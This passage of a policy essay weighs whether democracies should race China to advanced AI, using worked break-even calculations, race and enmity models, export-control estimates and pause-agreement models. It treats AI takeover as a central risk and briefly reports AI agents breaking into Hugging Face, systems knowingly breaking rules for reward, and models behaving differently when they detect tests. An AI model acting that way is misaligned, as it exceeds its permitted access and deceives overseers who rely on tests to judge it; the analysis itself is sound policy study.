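The numerator is the takeover risk that racing adds, and the denominator is how much racing lowers the overall chance of an authoritarian winner. Racing is worth its risks if L is higher than L*.

Suppose restraint carries a 20% chance of takeover and otherwise gives a democracy a 70% chance of winning, and racing raises that 70% to 85%. The table shows how L* depends on the takeover risk under racing. These figures are also invented.

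| Policy | AI takeover | Democratic winner | Authoritarian winner | L* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restraint | 20% | 56% | 24% | |
| Racing | 21% | 67% | 12% | 8% |
| Racing | 25% | 64% | 11% | 39% |
| Racing | 30% | 59.5% | 10.5% | 74% |
| Racing | 35% | 55% | 10% | 105% |

If racing adds one percentage point of takeover risk, it is worth that risk when L, the share of the future's value lost if an authoritarian state wins, exceeds 8%. If it adds five points, L has to exceed 39%. L was 44% in the earlier worked example, close enough to this threshold that a small change to the inputs would reverse the conclusion. If racing adds ten points, L has to exceed 74%. In the earlier table on the value of ordinary abundance, L was that high only when abundance was worth less than 0.01, though a real chance of futures worse than extinction could also raise L to that level.

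In the last row L* is about 105%, so racing is worthwhile only if authoritarian rule would be worse than extinction. Racing lowers the chance of a democratic winner from 56% to 55%, because AI takeover prevents so many of the victories that racing was supposed to secure. It replaces authoritarian winners, and a few democratic ones, with AI takeover. With these figures, racing lowers the chance of a democratic winner whenever it pushes the takeover risk above about 34%.

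Some officials might accept that exchange. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes a warning from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that the thinking behind the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" could return, and that governments might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI to avoid falling behind. Taken literally, the slogan implies that L is above 100%.

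The formula also gives the most extra takeover risk that a person should accept for a given L. With the same values of p₀, q₀ and q₁, the limit is about 1.3 percentage points for someone who puts L at 11%, about 5.7 points at 44%, and about 8.5 points at 64%.

The results are just as sensitive to how much racing improves the democracy's chance of winning. If racing raised that chance from 70% to only 75%, L would have to be at least 95% to justify five extra percentage points of takeover risk. If racing raised it from 90% to 95%, L would have to be at least 118%, so a democracy with a comfortable lead has less reason to race.

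The calculations so far give AI takeover a value of zero. If a future run by AIs keeps a fraction m of V_D, the loss from each extra takeover is (1 − m) × V_D instead of V_D, so L* is multiplied by 1 − m. If m is 0.2, which is within the range one forum commenter guessed, the 39% in the table falls to 31% and the 105% falls to 84%. If takeover would be worse than extinction, m is negative and L* rises.

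### Why mutual hostility is dangerous

The table treats the takeover risk added by racing as fixed, but that risk also depends on how much each side fears the other's victory. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI succeeds rather than causing a disaster.

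A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At an enmity of 0, a team does not mind who wins, while at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A democratic state that cared only about the value of the future, and measured it in units of V_D, would have an enmity equal to L.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to the team, where s is the level of safety that all the teams have chosen. But with n teams it would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases it has made a disaster more likely by ε. The gain and the cost balance when

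s = μ / (e × n)

so the chance of disaster is 1 − μ / (e × n), or zero if e × n is no more than μ. Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when every team knows every capability. The table applies their formulas to two teams, with μ set to 1.

| Enmity (e) | Chance of disaster if neither team knows any capability | Chance of disaster if both teams know both capabilities |
|---|---|---|
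| 0.25 | 0% | 23% |
| 0.50 | 0% | 42% |
| 0.75 | 33% | 56% |
| 1 | 50% | 67% |

Hostility helps neither team. At an enmity of 1 with capabilities unknown, both teams cut their safety to 0.5. Because they cut it equally, each still wins half the time, but half of those wins end in disaster, so each team can expect half the value it would get if both were fully safe. At an enmity of 0.5, increasing the number of teams from two to five raises the risk of disaster from 0% to 60%.

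Knowledge is dangerous in this model because it lets the stronger team work out how much safety it must sacrifice to win. That team always wins, but it has to cut safety until the weaker team no longer finds it worthwhile to take the even greater risks needed to overtake it. The cuts are largest when the weaker team is hostile and nearly as capable.

In the model, every team has the same enmity, but real governments can differ. A ruler might also fear a rival's victory because he would lose power, even if the world would lose little. Governments can also provoke enmity. American leaders who call a Chinese victory a catastrophe, and hint that they would use an American victory to bring down the Chinese government, give that government a strong reason to take risks. A campaign to persuade people that L is large could therefore also raise p.

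*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) supports part of this account. Participants in a simplified race responded to their opponent's earlier choices, and those who had fallen behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. Governments have advisers and more to lose than players in a game, but the result suggests that a longer lead could make the leader safer and the follower more reckless.

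### Which country is more likely to lose control of its AI?

The two models above treat the competitors as equally careful. Suppose instead that the chance of takeover is 20% if a democracy is the first to build the decisive AI and 30% if an authoritarian state is. Raising the democracy's chance of being first from 70% to 85% then lowers the average risk from 23% to 21.5%, so racing could add up to 1.5 points of risk through haste without making takeover more likely overall. If the authoritarian state were more careful, with a 10% risk, the same change would raise the average by 1.5 points. Even a large difference in how careful the countries are thus has a modest effect on the decision to race, unless racing greatly changes who comes first.

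Anthropic's paper on AI leadership, *2028* (2026), gives the main evidence that Chinese developers do less about catastrophic risks. As of 2025, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results, and none had disclosed tests for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers. An American government testing centre found that DeepSeek's R1-0528 model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common method of bypassing its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. Chinese laboratories also often publish their models' weights, which lets anyone remove the safeguards.

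Most of this evidence concerns misuse, in which a model obeys the wrong person, rather than AI takeover. But a laboratory that skips fairly easy tests for misuse may well skip harder tests for hidden aims. Anthropic also competes with these laboratories and wants the American government to restrict their access to chips, so it has an interest in how the comparison turns out.

A LessWrong post of June 2026 argued the opposite, based partly on remarks by Victor Shih, an expert on Chinese politics. Because the Chinese Communist Party is preoccupied with staying in power, it should see a data centre full of superhuman minds as something like an invasion, and so be readier to stop. The author thought the party was probably planning to place officials in companies to watch for AI that might escape control. China had also put other goals ahead of speed. It had refused American H200 chips after the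 United States lifted a ban on selling them, because it wanted to develop its own chip industry, and it had publicised court rulings that protect workers from AI.

The author also saw weaknesses in this case. Officials under pressure to win might ignore a problem or fix it superficially, as the Chernobyl disaster suggests. A worried Chinese engineer would have to persuade the party privately, while an American could go to the press. The party's fear of losing power could also make it race, if it expected a victorious America to overthrow it.

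Evidence from later in 2026 weakens both cases. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Rendall and colleagues cite investigations of the incident as evidence that AI systems already knowingly break rules to get reward. They also note that leading systems can often detect tests and sometimes behave differently as a result. American laboratories have not solved these problems, though they may publish more evaluations. However, METR, an independent American evaluator, was able to investigate the break-in and publish its findings, which is an advantage of a more open system.

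China's government has shown little eagerness to stop either. In September, Amodei called for a slowdown in an essay that also urged the American government to deny China advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reported China's hostile response. For *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*, Forlini (2026) consulted experts who doubted that the two presidents would agree to slow down. But China's response to a plan that combines a slowdown with a ban on chip sales is weak evidence of whether it would accept a slowdown alone.

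Chinese developers probably do less safety work now, which is a reason to estimate a somewhat higher takeover risk if they win. How either government would respond to a clear warning is much less certain.

### The case for a democratic lead

The best-known advocates of an American lead argue that it would reduce the danger of takeover, not that speed is worth any risk. Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver", because America could use part of it for extra alignment work at the most dangerous moment. He argued that America could then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength.

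Anthropic similarly argues that if American and Chinese laboratories are neck and neck, companies will feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments will hesitate to regulate. It wants democracies to be 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028, and thinks China would be more willing to cooperate on safety if America had a large advantage. It objects to the word "race" because the word suggests that one side will win for good. Anthropic expects a continuing contest over the rules and values that govern AI.

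Amodei earlier proposed an "entente strategy", which Mateusz examines in detail for the research group Convergence Analysis. Under this strategy, a coalition of democracies would gain a clear advantage in AI and offer its benefits to countries that supported the coalition's efforts to promote democracy. By September 2026 Amodei had become more worried about speed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argues that companies must slow the improvement of their models so that work on the risks can keep up. He still thinks that not building AI at all could leave it in the hands of authoritarian powers.

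If these advocates are right, p₁ might be lower than p₀. Suppose that building a lead and then using it to work on safety cut the takeover risk from 20% to 18% and raised the democracy's chance of winning from 70% to 85%. L* would then be about −17%, so racing would be the better policy even if it made no difference who won. Much of the disagreement about racing is therefore about whether it raises or lowers the takeover risk, and people who agree about L can still disagree about this.

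### Why critics expect racing to backfire

Rendall and colleagues doubt that America would use its lead as Aschenbrenner hoped. His plan works only if China doesn't attack while America approaches superintelligence, and then either accepts American terms or loses a war that does tolerable damage. The plan also requires an American government that cares about safety, and Rendall and colleagues think the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned. If America did gain a monopoly, a would-be American dictator could seize it.

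In September 2026, six leading AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. But Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, points out that the accord has no penalties and no limit on speed. In Gan's model, three competing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Under a common rule chosen for their joint benefit, they would take 69 months. A company that slows down alone achieves much less, because its rivals slow down only part of the way. The model includes no foreign rival, so the hurry comes entirely from commercial competition and from each company's neglect of the risk it imposes on the others. A government that blamed the whole pace of AI development on China would overlook these causes.

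A second objection is that racing makes the rival race too. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), advocates see a prisoner's dilemma in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, but the paper argues that racing is dangerous for the country that does it and makes opponents more likely to race. Suppose that America adds five percentage points of takeover risk by racing, but China speeds up in response and America's chance of winning stays at 70%. L* is then 333%, which means that an authoritarian future would have to be more than twice as bad as the democratic one is good to justify racing.

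Observers disagree about how far China is already racing. Rendall and colleagues see little of the secrecy that surrounded the nuclear arms race, and they quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Anthropic argues that the Chinese government has invested tens of billions of dollars in AI and chips and is highly motivated to lead. Alibaba's chief executive has also announced a plan to reach superintelligence, backed by more than $53 billion. But Alibaba's plan does not show that the Chinese government intends to dominate the world, and the government may want to lead the AI industry without trying to reach superintelligence first.

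Racing could also start a war. If one side believed the other was about to gain permanent military superiority, it might attack first. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) argues that America has a selfish reason to hold back, since a preventive war with a comparable power would do America enormous harm even if it won. A war that destroyed most of the future's value would have the same effect as takeover in the break-even formula, so p₁ should include the chance of such a war.

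Mateusz breaks the argument for racing into four claims: (1) AI could let a superpower dominate the world, (2) it would be good for America to be that superpower, (3) America could build such AI soon enough to justify the effort, and (4) racing would still be America's best policy after its rivals react. A large L supports only the second claim. Mateusz is especially doubtful about the third, because America failed to achieve its aims in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq despite being far stronger than its opponents. The formula also assumes that someone wins whenever there is no takeover. If a stand-off between two heavily armed powers is more likely, racing gains less but is just as risky.

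### Lengthening a lead without going faster

Most real policies only lengthen or shorten a lead, and some do so without adding any haste. Safety rules, for example, can shorten a lead by making training more expensive. Astral Codex Ten estimated that the main American proposals would add about 1% to the cost of training a large model, and that the next round might add another 1%. America had about ten times as much computing power as China, so the largest model it could train would go from 10 times the size of China's to about 9.8 times.

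Suppose that scrapping such rules raised the democracy's chance of winning from 70% to 70.5% and the takeover risk from 20% to 21%. L* would then be about 144%, so even someone who believed that an authoritarian victory would destroy nearly all of the future's value could want to keep the rules.

Unlike speeding up, export controls slow the follower. If they raised q from 70% to 85% without changing p, L* would be zero, and anyone who thinks L is positive should favour them. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* estimates that in 2024 the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips and China about 15%, and attributes most of America's lead to this difference. It argues that enforcing the controls properly would cost at most a few hundred million dollars and could decide whether America's lead shrinks to almost nothing by 2030 or lasts until 2035 and beyond.

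American policy has not followed this reasoning consistently. Rendall and colleagues note that the government has repeatedly loosened controls on powerful chips. Astral Codex Ten pointed out that some of the loudest opponents of safety regulation say regulation would help China win, yet also supported selling China the chips. By its figures, the proposed sales would have cut America's advantage in computing power from at least tenfold to about twofold, far more than any safety rule would.

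*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how much time such measures could gain. In the model, the follower starts six months behind and initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader's discoveries. If the leader stopped, the follower would gradually run out of discoveries to use, so it would need 12 months to catch up instead of six. The table shows the effect of different measures when the leader pauses for as long as it can without losing its lead, while continuing its safety research.

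| Measure | Months for the follower to catch up | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 29% |
| Halve the growth of the follower's research capacity | 13.3 | 24% |
| Cut the speed of the follower's own research by 25% | 13.5 | 24% |
| Halve the rate at which the leader's knowledge spreads | 14.9 | 18% |

Without any pause, the chance of catastrophe is 80%. The first two measures represent chip restrictions and the last represents better security at the leader's laboratories, so in this scenario protecting secrets helps more than restricting chips. Gan chose the inputs for illustration, and the results depend heavily on the assumption that the danger ends when the first country finishes. If the follower goes on to complete its own AI, the chance of catastrophe is 94% even with the 12-month pause.

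Unilateral restraint can be as dangerous as its opponents fear if it is badly designed. In Gan's model, a monthly limit on risk lowers the leader's own chance of catastrophe but raises the world's from 80% to 97%. The limit causes most of the delay near the end, when AI is most dangerous, and lets a reckless follower catch up then. A leader that kept to the slow pace that would be best without a foreign rival would fall behind after about 14 months.

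Export controls may also increase hostility, as China's response to Amodei's essay suggests. In the enmity model, hostility makes both sides less careful. A lead from chip controls would reduce takeover risk only if the leader used the extra time for safety, and commercial competition might use up that time first.

### When an agreement beats both options

A reliable agreement could reduce haste on both sides. Suppose it lowered the takeover risk to 10% and left a democracy with a 70% chance of winning. Racing, with a takeover risk of 25% and an 85% chance of democratic victory, would be better than the agreement only if L exceeded 95%, whereas it beats unilateral restraint once L exceeds 39%. Someone who puts L at 60% should therefore prefer an agreement most, then racing, then unilateral restraint.

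Governments that dislike each other could have selfish reasons to agree to pause. Armstrong and colleagues capped enmity at 1, the level at which a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, let a disaster be much worse than losing. In their model, two states choose whether to pause or to race, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If both fear losing control enough, each prefers to pause whatever the other does. If they fear it too little, both race, especially when they are nearly level. In between, both may prefer a joint pause but race because they do not trust each other. A weaker state may also race while the stronger one pauses, because it sees a chance to overtake.

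Two models of competing firms give similar results. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), firms race when the danger is low, hold back when it is high, and could do either in between. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), firms facing a high risk of disaster want to stop if and only if their rivals stop. When they cannot observe one another well, each waits for the others to give up first. Fear of disaster can make an agreement attractive, but the parties still need a way to check that everyone is keeping it.

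*Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reports that in December 2026 Amodei was willing to support a pause if China joined and others could verify it, but warned against an American pause alone. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (2026) adds that he doubted a joint halt would last. He preferred to slow AI worldwide through national regulation, chip export controls and limits on distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs).

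Gan's model gives a reason for that doubt. Computing power keeps growing during a pause, so the longer the pause lasts, the faster a country could advance if it secretly resumed development. The other country would have less time to notice and respond, and would need more monitoring to deter cheating. Eventually the cost of monitoring would exceed what one of the countries gained from cooperating. In Gan's example, this happens after about 19 months. If both countries also commit to safety research that the other can verify, the agreement can last about 25 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends it to about 32 months, while doubling the cost rules it out from the start.

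Extreme danger can also undermine an agreement. In a version of the model where a race would bring an 80% chance of catastrophe, the leader would at first keep waiting even if the follower cheated. The follower would know this, so the leader's threat to restart development would not deter it. The threat becomes credible only after about six months, once safety research has made a race less dangerous.

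These dates depend on invented payoffs, and repeated renewals or better inspection technology could extend them. Still, they show how much a long pause would require. In the AI Futures Project's Plan A, which Gan uses as a test case, the United States and China pause AI development at the level of top human experts in 2035 and restart it in 2040. Inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and training would take place only in facilities they had checked. This five-year pause is nearly twice as long as the agreement lasts in Gan's example, even with monitoring costs halved.
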